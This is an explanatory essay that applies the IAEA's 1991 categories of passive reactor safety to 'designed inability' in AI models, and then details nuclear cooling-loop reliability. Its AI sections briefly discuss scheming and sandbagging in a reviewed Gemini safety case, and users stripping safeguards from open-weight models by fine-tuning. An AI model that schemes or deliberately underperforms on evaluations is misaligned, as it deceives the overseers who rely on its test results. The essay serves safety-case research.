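# IAEA categories of passive safety and the grading of designed AI inability

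## Passive safety in reactors and designed inability in AI models

Passive safety means protecting a nuclear power plant with devices that need little or no outside input. They work without an electricity supply or an operator, and often without a start signal. In 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear technology, published *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants*, which sorts passive features into four categories, A to D, by how self-contained they are.

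Designed inability, a newer idea than passive safety, means that an AI model lacks a capability, or fails to show it, because its developers intended that. The capability is usually a dangerous one, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A pump may lose its power supply and a user may remove a model's safeguards, so reactor designers and AI developers both want protection that holds when everything around it has failed. The grading used for reactors might therefore be applied to AI models, but whether it fits depends on details of both technologies.

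### Heat after shutdown

A reactor makes heat by splitting heavy atoms, mostly uranium, in a chain reaction. Each split releases neutrons, some of which split more atoms. Pushing neutron-absorbing control rods into the core stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. Control rods cannot change the rate of this decay. The IAEA counts decay heat among the hazards inherent in a nuclear plant. The heat decreases with time, but for a good while after shutdown it can still damage or melt the fuel if nothing carries it away.

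A safety function is what a feature must achieve to keep the plant safe, such as stopping the chain reaction or removing the heat. Quite different equipment can perform the same function.

A motor-driven pump that pushes cooling water through the core in an emergency is an active safety feature. It stands idle in normal operation, so something has to detect the trouble and start it, and it then needs electricity for as long as the heat keeps coming. If the grid connection and the backup generators both fail, the water stops. A tank of water mounted above the core can do the same job by gravity once a valve opens. Other designs rely on natural circulation, in which water heated by the fuel becomes lighter and rises, gives up its heat to a pool or the outside air, then cools and sinks back to the fuel. The heat itself drives this flow, so a power cut does not stop it. The tank and the circulation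 loop count as passive because the IAEA draws the line at reliance on external power, signals or forces. The IAEA adds that passive devices can still break and that people can still tamper with them deliberately, which is most of the problem with AI models.

### Training a model and giving people access to it

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function, whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two of the network's nodes. During pretraining, the network predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad general knowledge. Developers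 clean and filter the text before pretraining, and they can leave out dangerous material at that point.

Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller set of data. It can make a model better at reading radiological images or teach it to refuse certain requests. It changes the same weights that pretraining set but takes much less effort. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from stronger ones. How little effort fine-tuning takes matters a good deal for any claim that a model cannot do something.

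A capability can depend on more than a model's weights. A user can paste a textbook chapter into the prompt (the text the model receives with a request), and the model can use the chapter without any change to its weights. Developers also connect models to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A claim that an AI cannot do something may be true of the model but false of the system, or vice versa.

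Who can alter a model depends on how its developer releases it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one that takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure, possibly with extra steps before and after the model, and returns text. The developer keeps the weights, and so can watch what users do, add a filter or withdraw the service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress that the developer cannot recall the weights after release. The developer also cannot see what becomes of them, and users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Users sometimes do this by accident, because even fine-tuning on harmless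 data can erode a model's safety training.

Tse and colleagues also concede that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the misuse risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Discussions of open weights often leave this out. The worst case still has to include those actors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models to cover the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning.

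### The safety case and the inability argument

Reactor engineering and AI both use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for an ordered argument, backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965. Buhl and colleagues list four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence behind those arguments, and the scope within which all this holds. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides whether to accept it.

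The idea that such an argument can rest on a model's incapacity goes back, in its current form, to *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). The paper sorts arguments for AI safety into four kinds and explains them with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet; in a control argument, he is in jail; in a trustworthiness argument, he does not steal; and in a deference argument, the head of a security firm vouches that the diamond is safe. The infant is harmless wherever he is, and for an inability argument Clymer and colleagues likewise require AI systems to be unable to cause a catastrophe "even if they were open-sourced and all restrictions were removed".

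To establish this, a developer has to defend six claims:

1. A red team, meaning people who attack a system in order to find its weaknesses, has identified how users or the AI itself could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restrained them. In one example, a terrorist asks a chatbot for detailed instructions for a bioweapon.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, safe stand-ins for the real thing, such that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies. For the bioweapon, the proxy is to score above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development.
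3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it to pass them, for instance on human demonstrations.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever capability the model has.
5. The model will stay incapable throughout its deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the users and AI systems that might really try.

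The last three cause most of the difficulty. If fine-tuning does not reliably elicit a hidden capability, a model's failure on a test after fine-tuning is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. Clymer and colleagues concede that nobody understands very well when fine-tuning is reliable in this way. The training data may be too thin, or the model may be able to do the task by a route that the demonstrations do not show. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the fine-tuning.

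Buhl and colleagues offer two remedies for the fifth claim. A developer can keep monitoring the model after release, which requires that the weights stay secure. Or it can forecast how far the model's capabilities might rise and show a comfortable margin of safety, for example by showing that the model also fails much easier versions of the task. A developer who publishes the weights can use only the second remedy. They sketch a possible margin that covers one year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, plus additional training with over 10% of the computing used in pretraining. Beyond that buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case.

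A claim of inability must hold with every restriction removed, which excludes many of the measures developers use. Output filters, staff who read flagged conversations, and terms of service are all control measures, so they do not count. Clymer and colleagues also list unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge, among their control arguments. This classification is slightly odd, since the change is in the weights themselves and remains when someone downloads them.

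Later work still uses the argument, but it has proved hard to complete. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) turned it into a template for safety cases about hacking, defining inability as the absence of a capability "even absent any safeguards". In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. According to Google DeepMind, severe harm from scheming would require both top human-level stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's grasp of its own circumstances. The company's tests indicated that the model lacked the necessary capabilities.

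*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that case that took about four person-months. The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model does poorly on the tested tasks, and only weak support to the claim that it lacks the capabilities that matter in deployment. Google DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The RobotCorp example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) has a related gap. Its inability branch rests on the assumption that scheming harms require stealth and situational awareness, and the full case has to compensate with a breakdown of risk pathways and added controls.

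Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments strong on practicality and on the confidence they can give, but weak on scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. This limit has begun to matter in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. As general models become more capable, they are less likely to lack dangerous capabilities by chance, so developers who want a model to be incapable in some field will probably have to make it so deliberately.

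### Inability by design

The six claims apply regardless of why a model fails. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. GPT-2 is harmless because it is generally weak; nobody tried to keep any particular knowledge from it. Testers can find an undesigned inability like this, but the next, larger model may not share it.

Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases that rest on findings of this sort. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that testing is one step among many. Safety engineers usually eliminate hazards where possible, then reduce the risk from those that remain. But AI developers have a reason to rely so heavily on tests. After reviewing 112 studies, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety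 Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover a model's capabilities after training rather than specifying them in advance. Feakins and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can completely design out knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, given the scale of pretraining data.

Design evidence is still useful because, as Barrett and colleagues found, a model's behaviour on specific tasks does not establish that it lacks a capability. If a developer can show that the model was not trained on the relevant texts, there is some reason to expect it to fail even on tasks that nobody thought to test. But a filter can miss documents, and a model may infer some of the missing material. A designed inability therefore needs testing as well, and testers can use the record of how the developer produced it to decide where to look for weaknesses.

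Developers can bring about an inability in three ways, and a single subject, the handling of dangerous viruses, will do to illustrate them.

- **Absent capability.** The developer filters texts on dangerous viruses out of the data before pretraining, and the model never learns the subject.
- **Removed capability.** The model learns the subject in pretraining, and the developer then applies unlearning until its answers are no better than guesses.
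- **Suppressed capability.** The model knows the subject and does not share it, because fine-tuning taught it to refuse or because a filter outside the model blocks the answer.

A user may not be able to tell whether a capability is filtered, removed or absent, since none of the three produces a useful answer. They differ when someone interferes. If the filter is taken away, the suppressed knowledge is still there. If the capability was removed, it is an open question whether the knowledge has left the weights or has only become hard to reach. If the capability is absent, an attacker has to supply the missing material, though a prompt, a web search or a round of fine-tuning may be enough.

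The IAEA based its four categories of passive safety on what a feature needs from outside in order to work, which is also how an engineer would compare the pump, the tank and the circulation loop. Does a scheme that grades how a reactor feature works also sort absent, removed and suppressed capabilities in AI models?

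## How the IAEA scheme sorts a safety feature

The scheme's exact wording determines whether it can also sort a model's missing capabilities, because a detail such as what opens a valve can change a feature's category. The categories take up about three pages of an appendix to TECDOC-626, a 24-page document the IAEA published in 1991. The agency's *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants*, published in October 2023, calls TECDOC-626 "the most common reference" for classifying passive components and systems.

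### Västerås and Vienna

By the late 1980s designers were describing new reactors as passive or inherently safe, mostly without defining the terms and sometimes with contradictory definitions. The IAEA held a technical meeting in Västerås, Sweden, from 30 May to 2 June 1988 to settle the terms. *Report of Foreign Travel by C. W. Forsberg* (Forsberg, 1988) is a first-hand account of it. Charles Forsberg, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, attended with Peter Lang of the US Department of Energy and counted 25 participants from 12 countries, who presented 13 papers. The Swedish reactor builder ABB Atom hosted the meeting, and its engineer Tor Pedersen chaired it.

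Many of the early papers conflicted. After everyone had presented, Pedersen listed each term with its proposed definitions, and the group discussed them until it reached a rough consensus. Forsberg credits an Italian participant, L. Noviello, with working out how each term would sound to the public. Italy's parliament had decided after Chernobyl that existing reactors did not suit the country.

A small group of consultants improved the draft in Vienna in October 1988. The IAEA then sent it to organisations working on gas-cooled reactors, liquid-metal-cooled reactors and nuclear fusion. The consultants met again in December 1990 to redraft the text in response to the comments. They did not accept every comment, because some rested on misunderstandings and others contradicted each other or the criteria they had already fixed.

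Those criteria account for much of the scheme's shape. Each definition had to match the word's everyday meaning, as people use it when talking about cars, aircraft and chemical plants. Anyone who understood a component also had to be able to tell quickly whether it met the definition. The IAEA took this to rule out numerical limits, because showing that a component meets one takes analysis, assumptions and computer programs, all of which people can dispute. Finally, every definition had to pass what the drafters called a "sanity test" by not allowing anyone to describe Three Mile Island or Chernobyl as inherently safe on the information available before the American plant's partial meltdown in 1979 and the Soviet reactor's explosion in 1986. The restriction to earlier information matters because, with hindsight, almost any definition could exclude both plants.

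As a result, the categories contain no probabilities, temperatures or hours. Two engineers who disagree about how often a valve sticks can still agree on its category.

The drafters defined terms already in use, including some they did not endorse, and hoped that a definition would in some cases reduce a term's use. They thought "walkaway safe" unnecessary, for instance, because it might suggest that staff could actually leave after an accident.

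### Inherent safety

The IAEA defines an inherent safety characteristic as safety achieved "by the elimination of a specified hazard" through the choice of material and design concept. In its example, a plant that contains no combustible materials is inherently safe against fire, whatever happens during an accident, including structural collapse and operator error. Forsberg (1989), in *Developmental Light-Water Reactor Program*, gives the simpler example of water, which is inherently safe against fire. Reactors cooled by liquid sodium lack this characteristic because sodium burns.

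The drafters took the idea of inherent safety from the chemical industry. They drew on *Cheaper, Safer Plants* (second edition, 1985) by the British safety expert Trevor Kletz, and strongly recommended it. Kletz never explicitly defined inherent safety, so they condensed a definition from his concepts. They made clear that the nuclear version was not new. In 1961, a European evaluation of the nuclear-powered ship *Savannah* had described the inherent safety features of a pressurised water reactor in terms that agreed with both Kletz and the new definition.

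The IAEA equates inherent safety with absolute safety and allows for no failure of any kind. The 1988 Västerås draft was less strict. In the version that Forsberg brought back, an inherent safety feature keeps the plant safe through the laws of nature alone, provided the original configuration does not change. The final text of 1991 instead requires that no change of configuration, from inside or outside, can lead to an unsafe state. A design in which the chain reaction dies down by itself as the core heats up, but only while the core keeps its shape, could have met the draft definition but does not meet the final one.

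A whole plant would be inherently safe only if its designers had eliminated every inherent hazard. The IAEA lists these hazards as radioactive fission products and their decay heat, excess reactivity (which can make the power surge), and the energy that high temperatures, high pressures and chemical reactions can release. The drafters judged that nobody could eliminate all of these in a power reactor of practical size, so they advised against calling an entire plant or reactor inherently safe without naming the hazard. The IAEA repeated this advice in 2023.

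Categories A to D sort only the engineered features that designers add to guard against a remaining hazard. Inherent safety means the hazard has been eliminated, so it falls outside the categories. Even category A, which has the strictest tests, is distinct from inherent safety. A concrete fire wall, for example, would belong in category A because it needs no signal, power or motion, but it is there because something in the plant can burn, and it may crack. A plant without combustible materials has no fire hazard, so there is no feature to categorize.

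### What a change to the safe state needs

The appendix on the categories starts from a simple observation. A component or system with a safety function must have at least two states, one for normal operation and one in which it performs the safety function. According to the IAEA, a change from the normal state to the safety state has three requirements:

- "intelligence", meaning a signal or a change in some parameter that starts the action;
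- power and a potential difference, or a motive force, to bring about the change;
- the means to continue operating in the new state.

"Intelligence" here means a signal, not thinking, and it covers both an electrical signal from a control room and a fall in pressure that makes a valve open by itself. A passive feature may therefore have a trigger, as long as the trigger is part of the process that the feature guards.

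A component or system is passive when it meets all three requirements in a self-contained manner, and active when it needs external inputs. A tank of water above the core has its own motive force, gravity, and the water keeps flowing until the tank is empty. But if the outlet valve opens only on an outside signal, the tank still needs an external input to start, so it belongs in category D.

The IAEA never defines exactly what counts as "external", which is a gap in a scheme that depends on the word, but its examples help to fill it. Passive features may rely on natural laws, the properties of materials and internally stored energy, so gravity does not count as an external force, although it acts on a valve from outside in the everyday sense. Forces that the process itself exerts, such as the pressure of the reactor's own water, do not count either. Even a battery is internal if it serves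 only the feature in question. Roughly, an external input is one that an accident elsewhere could cut off, such as grid electricity or an operator's action.

Structures are exempt from all this. The exemption appears in a parenthesis without explanation, but the reason follows from the idea of two states. A containment wall, which encloses the reactor, does the same thing before and during an accident. It does not have to change state, so there is nothing to start or power.

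### The four categories

The categories differ in which of four things a safety feature may involve. One is a moving working fluid, meaning the water, air or other fluid that does the feature's work, such as carrying heat away.

| Category | External signal | External power or force | Moving mechanical parts | Moving working fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | No |
| B | No | No | No | Yes |
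| C | No | No | Yes | Optional |
| D | Yes, to start the process | No, stored energy only | Allowed | Allowed |

**Category A** contains features in which nothing moves, apart from unavoidable changes of shape such as thermal expansion. Most of the IAEA's examples are barriers and buildings: the metal cladding around the fuel, the vessel and pipes that hold the pressure, and structures hardened against earthquakes. The category also includes core cooling systems in which heat leaves the fuel only by radiation and by conduction through solid parts when the chain reaction has stopped but the plant is still hot.

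Modular high-temperature gas-cooled reactors come close to this. The IAEA describes them as having a tall, narrow core that produces little heat for its volume, inside an uninsulated steel vessel. Their safety case does not depend on active circulation of the coolant, or even on the coolant being present. In most of these designs, the heat ends up in the building's concrete and the surrounding earth.

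**Category B** allows the fluid to move, but only because of the temperatures and pressures that arise when the feature is needed. One example is a reactor connected to a pool of water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons. In normal operation, a balance of pressures keeps the pool water out of the core. If something disturbs the balance, the water flows in, stops the chain reaction and cools the fuel. ABB Atom was developing a reactor of this type, called PIUS, at the time of the Västerås meeting. Forsberg and the others visited its test rig, in which electric heaters of up to 2.5 megawatts replaced the nuclear fuel.

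The category also includes cooling by air that rises past the containment walls and leaves through a stack. The IAEA does not distinguish between fluids, though it acknowledges that the choice of fluid may affect whether the function is available when needed.

**Category C** adds moving mechanical parts. Imbalances within the system or forces from the process must drive them, as when excess pressure lifts a spring-loaded relief valve. Another of the IAEA's examples is a venting system that starts when a rupture disc, a thin plate that breaks at a set pressure, bursts. The Västerås participants saw such a system under construction at the Forsmark plant. Forsberg reported that if the pressure in the containment rose too high, discs would burst and let the gas out through water scrubbers and a bed of rock, which would clean it before it reached the atmosphere.

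**Category D** covers the zone between active and passive, and its subtitle is "passive execution/active initiation". A signal from outside may start the process, which then runs as in the other categories. Without further limits almost anything could claim a place here, since many active systems contain some passive stage. To preserve the main advantages of passive systems, the IAEA adds conditions on how the process starts:

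- The energy must come from a store, such as a battery, a compressed gas or a raised tank. Ordinary alternating current from running machinery does not qualify.
- The only active components are controls, instruments and valves. A valve that starts the system must be single-action and rely on stored energy.
- Nobody starts the system by hand.

"Single-action" presumably means that the valve moves once, say from closed to open, and does not need to move again. A valve that operators or a computer keep adjusting would need power and signals throughout the emergency. Manual starts are banned for a similar reason, because designers want a passive system to work without human action.

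One category D example is a cooling system whose valves break open on demand. It is included only on the condition that someone can find a suitable way to qualify the devices that break the valves, presumably because testing such a valve would destroy it.

Later restatements are looser. The 1991 text presented the conditions for category D as examples of criteria that designers generally impose. *Passive Safety Systems and Natural Circulation in Water Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2009), an IAEA survey of advanced reactor designs, lists them simply as characteristics of the category and drops the requirement that valves be single-action. The IAEA's 2023 definition of a passive system covers systems that start either automatically or manually. A tank whose valve an operator opens by hand could therefore be a passive system under that definition and still fall outside category D. Anyone who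 borrows the scheme has to say which wording they are using, and the 1991 text is the sensible choice for the categories.

### Sorting five features

To sort a feature, an engineer first has to state its safety function and identify the components needed to perform it. The IAEA reserves the higher categories for systems in which every component needed for safety is passive, so in practice the least self-contained component sets the category. The engineer then checks whether the feature uses signals, power, moving parts or fluids.

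Fuel cladding is a sealed metal tube around the fuel that keeps the fission products in. It does this both in normal operation and in an accident, so nothing has to trigger it. It also needs no power, moving parts or moving fluid, so it belongs in category A. It is not an inherent safety characteristic, because the fission products are still inside and would escape if the tube failed.

A natural-circulation heat exchanger removes decay heat by circulating water from the reactor through tubes that sit in a pool. The heat keeps the water moving as long as the fuel is hotter than the pool. If the loop is always open, no signal has to start it, and the exchanger is in category B because the fluid moves but no mechanical part does.

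This classification depends on the loop being open, however. Many designers would want a valve in the pipe to avoid losing heat to the pool in normal operation. Adding one leaves the tubes, the pool and the physics unchanged but lowers the system's category. If the valve opens by itself when the pressure changes, the system drops to category C, and if it needs an electrical signal and battery power, the system drops to category D. The IAEA illustrates category D, the lowest, with almost exactly this case, a valve that actively opens and lets natural convection begin.

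**An accumulator with a check valve** An accumulator is a tank of water under compressed gas, usually nitrogen. A pipe connects it to the reactor, and a check valve in the pipe lets water flow only toward the reactor. In normal operation, the reactor's pressure is higher than the tank's and holds the valve shut. If a reactor pipe breaks, the reactor's pressure falls below the tank's, the valve opens, and the gas pushes water into the core until the tank is empty. The fall in pressure serves as the signal and the gas supplies the force, so the system needs neither from outside. But the valve is a moving mechanical part, so the injection system belongs in category C.

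The IAEA also lists accumulators among its examples for category A, but only as static components, meaning strong tanks that hold water. The system that injects the water needs the check valve too. An item of hardware therefore has no category until someone specifies what it is supposed to do and what else it needs to do it.

**Control rods that fall when trip logic releases them.** These rods stop the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Electromagnets hold them above the core. When instrument readings cross a limit, the trip logic (the circuits that trigger a shutdown) cuts the current to the magnets. The rods then fall into the core under their own weight, and gravity keeps them there. But the signal to release them comes from instruments and circuits outside the rods, which rules out categories A to C.

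The system meets the conditions for category D. Its energy is stored in the raised rods, and its only active components are instruments and controls. A design that relied on an operator to press the shutdown button would fail the third condition. The rods are also fail-safe with respect to a loss of power, which in the IAEA's sense means that this failure leads directly to a safe condition. When the current stops, the magnets release the rods, so no outside signal is needed in a blackout. But if the chain reaction speeds up while the electricity is still on, only the instruments and the logic can start the fall.

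A motor-driven pump is active because it depends on an outside signal and outside electricity, and so meets none of the three requirements on its own.

A pump whose motor runs on its own battery does not qualify for even the lowest category of passivity under the conditions in the IAEA's appendix, which limit active components to controls, instruments and valves. Read alone, a sentence in the IAEA's general discussion would admit the pump, because it places systems that use a dedicated battery to supply an active component in that category. The stricter reading seems better. A battery-driven valve only starts a process that gravity or gas pressure then carries on, whereas a battery-driven pump needs electricity throughout, so the water stops when the battery is flat.

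### The argument over check valves

The drafters had trouble classifying the check valve in the accumulator. They could separate passive components from active ones by whether a component needs external power, signals or forces, or by whether it has moving parts.

In Forsberg's record of the Västerås draft, a passive component does not depend on external input to function and "has no moving parts". It may undergo only changes such as those in pressure, temperature or fluid flow. A footnote named check valves, rupture discs, injectors and certain solid-state electronics as devices that needed special consideration before anyone could call them active or passive. The draft added that components that work by an irreversible change might count as passive, which would include a rupture disc because it cannot close again once it has burst.

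When the drafters took up the question again, they soon agreed that rupture discs were passive despite the "moving part", but they could not agree about check valves. A check valve needs no more outside help than a rupture disc, since fluid pressure alone operates both. According to the IAEA, the main objection was that some members felt check valves might not be reliable enough.

As this objection showed, accepting the disc and rejecting the valve on those grounds would have made "passive" a mark of approval, and the group would have had to judge the quality of every new device. Reliability depends on engineering, materials, manufacture and maintenance, and the drafters pointed out that both active and passive components can be very reliable or very unreliable. They decided to base the definition on a component's principle of operation, so a check valve is passive however well or badly it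 works. By testing for external inputs, they also avoided an ill-defined list of exceptions.

The drafters reused the rejected test when they developed degrees of passivity. Moving parts separate category C from category B, and moving fluids separate B from A. This is a reasonable compromise, though it makes the scheme less uniform than it looks. External inputs determine whether a feature is passive at all, and they also separate category D from the rest. Features in categories A to C all do without external inputs, so their ranking depends only on whether fluids or parts move.

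Later wording has brought back some of the old ambiguity. The IAEA's 2023 publication quotes a 2022 glossary that defines a passive component as one that works without external input, such as actuation, mechanical movement or a power supply. The Västerås draft had listed the same three things in defining an active component, but it treated mechanical movement as a separate reason to call a component active. A check valve should count as passive under the glossary's definition, because the fluid inside the pipe moves it, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that anything that moves is active.

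Forsberg, whom the IAEA lists among the contributors to the 1991 document, set a much stricter test for his own reactor programme at Oak Ridge than the one from Västerås. In his progress report of December 1989, he required safety systems that need no external input and have no moving mechanical or electrical systems, which excluded valves as well as pumps. Control rods could help to run the reactor, but its safety could not depend on them, because he regarded them as active components that might fail or invite misuse and sabotage. Only categories A and B would meet these requirements.

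## What a passivity category leaves unsaid about reliability

A passivity category records how little a safety feature needs from outside. An engineer cannot tell from it how often the feature works, how much heat it can remove or how long it lasts. The 1991 document includes several warnings about this. These limits still apply when the categories are used for AI models or anything else.

### The drafters' warnings

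The IAEA's appendix on the categories ends by warning that passivity is "not synonymous with reliability or availability, even less with assured adequacy". A reliable feature usually works when needed. An available feature is ready at the time, unlike a tank that staff have drained for maintenance. An adequate feature does enough once it works. An accumulator half the size it should be would be inadequate even if it opened perfectly every time, yet it would still belong in category C.

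The IAEA categories also do not rank features by merit, although their letters look like school marks. The IAEA describes a feature in a lower category as "not necessarily less desirable" than one in a higher category that performs the same function. The difference shows only how far the designers have applied the passive principle.

One reason to prefer a less passive feature is control. The IAEA notes that active designs with variable controls can perform a safety function much more precisely, which may matter most when staff are managing an accident. The gas pressure and the pipe determine how fast an accumulator empties. With a motor-driven pump, operators can raise or lower the flow, or stop it to save water for later.

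Passive features can also break or be sabotaged. A saboteur could close a valve in a cooling loop or drain the pool that absorbs its heat. Only an inherent safety characteristic would cover sabotage. The separate term "foolproof" would not, because the IAEA explains it as covering only faulty actions by well-meaning people.

The categories also leave out duration. The IAEA has a separate term for this, the grace period, which is how long a safety function continues without action by staff. To calculate it, engineers have to specify the accident and a limit on the radiation dose outside the plant. Two systems in category D could have grace periods as different as an hour and a week.

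The appendix notes that "passive" has a connotation of superior performance, which nobody should accept without evaluation and justification. It says an evaluation should consider reliability and availability in the short and long term and under adverse conditions, resistance to corrosion and slow deformation, the need for testing, and simplicity for the people who run the plant. It then presents the four categories as drawn "from these considerations", but the tests for the categories concern only signals, power, moving parts and moving fluids. An engineer could classify a badly corroded tank correctly without noticing the corrosion. Perhaps the drafters took the absence of moving parts as a rough stand-in for long life and easy testing, but the appendix does not explain how the categories follow from the considerations.

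### How a cooling loop can fail with every part intact

The gap between passivity and adequacy matters most for systems that rely on natural circulation. Such a system can suffer a functional failure, in which every part is intact but the natural process is too weak to do the job. *EPRI Guidance for Passive System Reliability Analysis* (Thornsbury, Howard and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the consultancy Jensen Hughes, contrasts these systems with active ones, for which engineers can often work out reliability from records of component failures. Such records cover discrete events, such as a pump failing to start, but may not show that a loop is circulating too slowly, since no component has failed.

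The pressure that drives natural circulation is

Δp = Δρ · g · H

where Δρ is the difference in average density between the cold, falling column of water and the hot, rising one, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), and H is the height of the cooler above the heat source. Take a density difference of 50 kg/m³ and a height of 10 metres. The driving pressure is then 50 × 9.81 × 10, or about 4,900 pascals (4.9 kPa). This is about a twentieth of atmospheric pressure, or the pressure under half a metre of water, and it has to overcome all the friction in the loop.

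Friction does not fall to match the lower driving pressure. The IAEA's 2009 survey of passive systems explained that pressure losses depend on local conditions, such as the water's speed and steam content, whether gravity or a pump drives the flow. Suppose debris in a pipe adds a loss of 1 kPa. That would use up a fifth of the loop's driving pressure, but only 0.2% of the pressure from a pump that supplied a hundred times as much. If the friction is uncertain, an engineer can specify a bigger pump, but a natural-circulation loop would need wider pipes, a taller building or hotter water.

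The loop partly corrects itself. If the flow slows, the water spends longer next to the fuel, becomes hotter and lighter, and so increases the driving pressure. In a simplified loop with a constant heat supply, turbulent flow and no boiling, the flow settles at a rate proportional to the cube root of the ratio of heat to resistance. Doubling the resistance therefore cuts the flow by only about a fifth, but the water heats up by about a quarter more as it passes the fuel, and the fuel may not have that much margin.

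The 2009 survey describes several other ways an intact system can underperform. An elevated tank drains into the core by gravity only if the weight of its water can overcome the reactor's pressure and push open the check valves. Ten metres of cold water exert about 98 kPa, roughly one atmosphere. The isolation valve can therefore open on command and no water will flow until something else has lowered the reactor's pressure to within about an atmosphere of the tank's. Steam from an overheating core can also hold the water back.

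Condensers remove heat by turning steam back into water on cold tubes, and even a small amount of air, nitrogen or hydrogen in the steam makes them much less effective. The gas does not condense, so it collects next to the film of water on the tube, and the steam has to diffuse through it. Accumulators are one source of nitrogen, so an accumulator that works as designed can make condensation in the steam generators less effective.

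Passive systems can also interfere with each other's flow, which classifying each system separately would not reveal. A core make-up tank is an elevated tank that feeds cold water to the core at the reactor's own pressure, often through the same pipe as the accumulators. The IAEA warns that the accumulators can noticeably change the flow from the make-up tank, and that in some layouts part of the tank's water may cool a steam generator instead of the core.

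Such failures come in degrees. According to *Probabilistic Analysis of Passive Safety System Reliability in Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, a passive system may operate in an intermediate or degraded mode, and the conditions that drive it change during an accident. A loop that removes 90% of the heat has neither fully succeeded nor fully failed. The plant heats up slowly, and because decay heat falls with time, the same rate of heat removal may be enough a day later. *Reliability Assessment of Passive Safety Systems for Nuclear Energy Applications*, a review of the available methods, therefore considers the usual division into success and failure poorly suited to passive systems.

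### Putting a number on functional failure

Suppose, as an invented example, that a loop's capacity to remove heat is normally distributed, with a mean of 120% of what the plant needs and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The loop falls short when its capacity is below 100%, two standard deviations under the mean. The probability of this is about 2.3%, or one in 44, even when nothing in the loop is broken.

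Now suppose the loop also has a valve that sticks once in a thousand demands. The total probability of failure is just under 2.4%. If the designers remove the valve and leave the loop permanently open, the system rises from category D to category B, and its probability of failure falls from 2.4% to 2.3%. This is as large a change of category as one could expect for a cooling loop, but it hardly affects reliability. With more margin in the loop and a less reliable valve, the same change might remove almost all of the risk.

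The 2.3% can mean two things. If the capacity varies from day to day, with the outside air temperature for instance, the loop will fall short on about one occasion in 44. But if the spread reflects the engineers' uncertainty about the friction in the pipes, the loop is either always adequate or always inadequate, and 2.3% is the chance that it is inadequate, in which case every plant with the same design would share the flaw.

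Real estimates need a model of the physics. One of the earliest structured approaches is Reliability Methods for Passive Systems (RMPS). Its users start with an accident in which the system has to act and choose a limit, such as a maximum fuel temperature, beyond which the system counts as having failed. They identify the critical parameters, whose variation could cause the system to cross that limit, and estimate how uncertain each one is. Then they simulate the flow and heat many times with different values of these parameters. The share of runs that cross the limit is an estimate of the probability of functional failure, which they can add to the analysis of the whole accident. Thornsbury and colleagues report that early users of RMPS had little guidance on handling the uncertainties and often fell back on pessimistic assumptions, so many of the analyses served as sensitivity studies.

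Assessment of Passive System Reliability (APSRA) starts from the boundary between success and failure. With two critical parameters, such as the fraction of gas in the steam and the temperature of the pool, the boundary is a curve with adequate cooling on one side and inadequate cooling on the other. With more parameters, it becomes a surface. Analysts map this "failure surface" with simulations, then calculate the probability that real conditions lie beyond it. Thornsbury and colleagues consider APSRA a significant advance because it connects the physics directly to a probability, but it requires many simulations and each analysis covers only one system.

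Both methods require so much computing that it is a serious obstacle. If a system fails once in 10,000 demands, 100,000 random simulations will produce only about ten failures. Analysts therefore often fit a simple formula to a limited number of full simulations and sample from the formula instead. *Reliability Assessment of Passive Safety Systems for Nuclear Energy Applications* recommends carefully measuring the formula's errors and concentrating the full simulations close to the point of failure, where errors most affect the reliability estimate.

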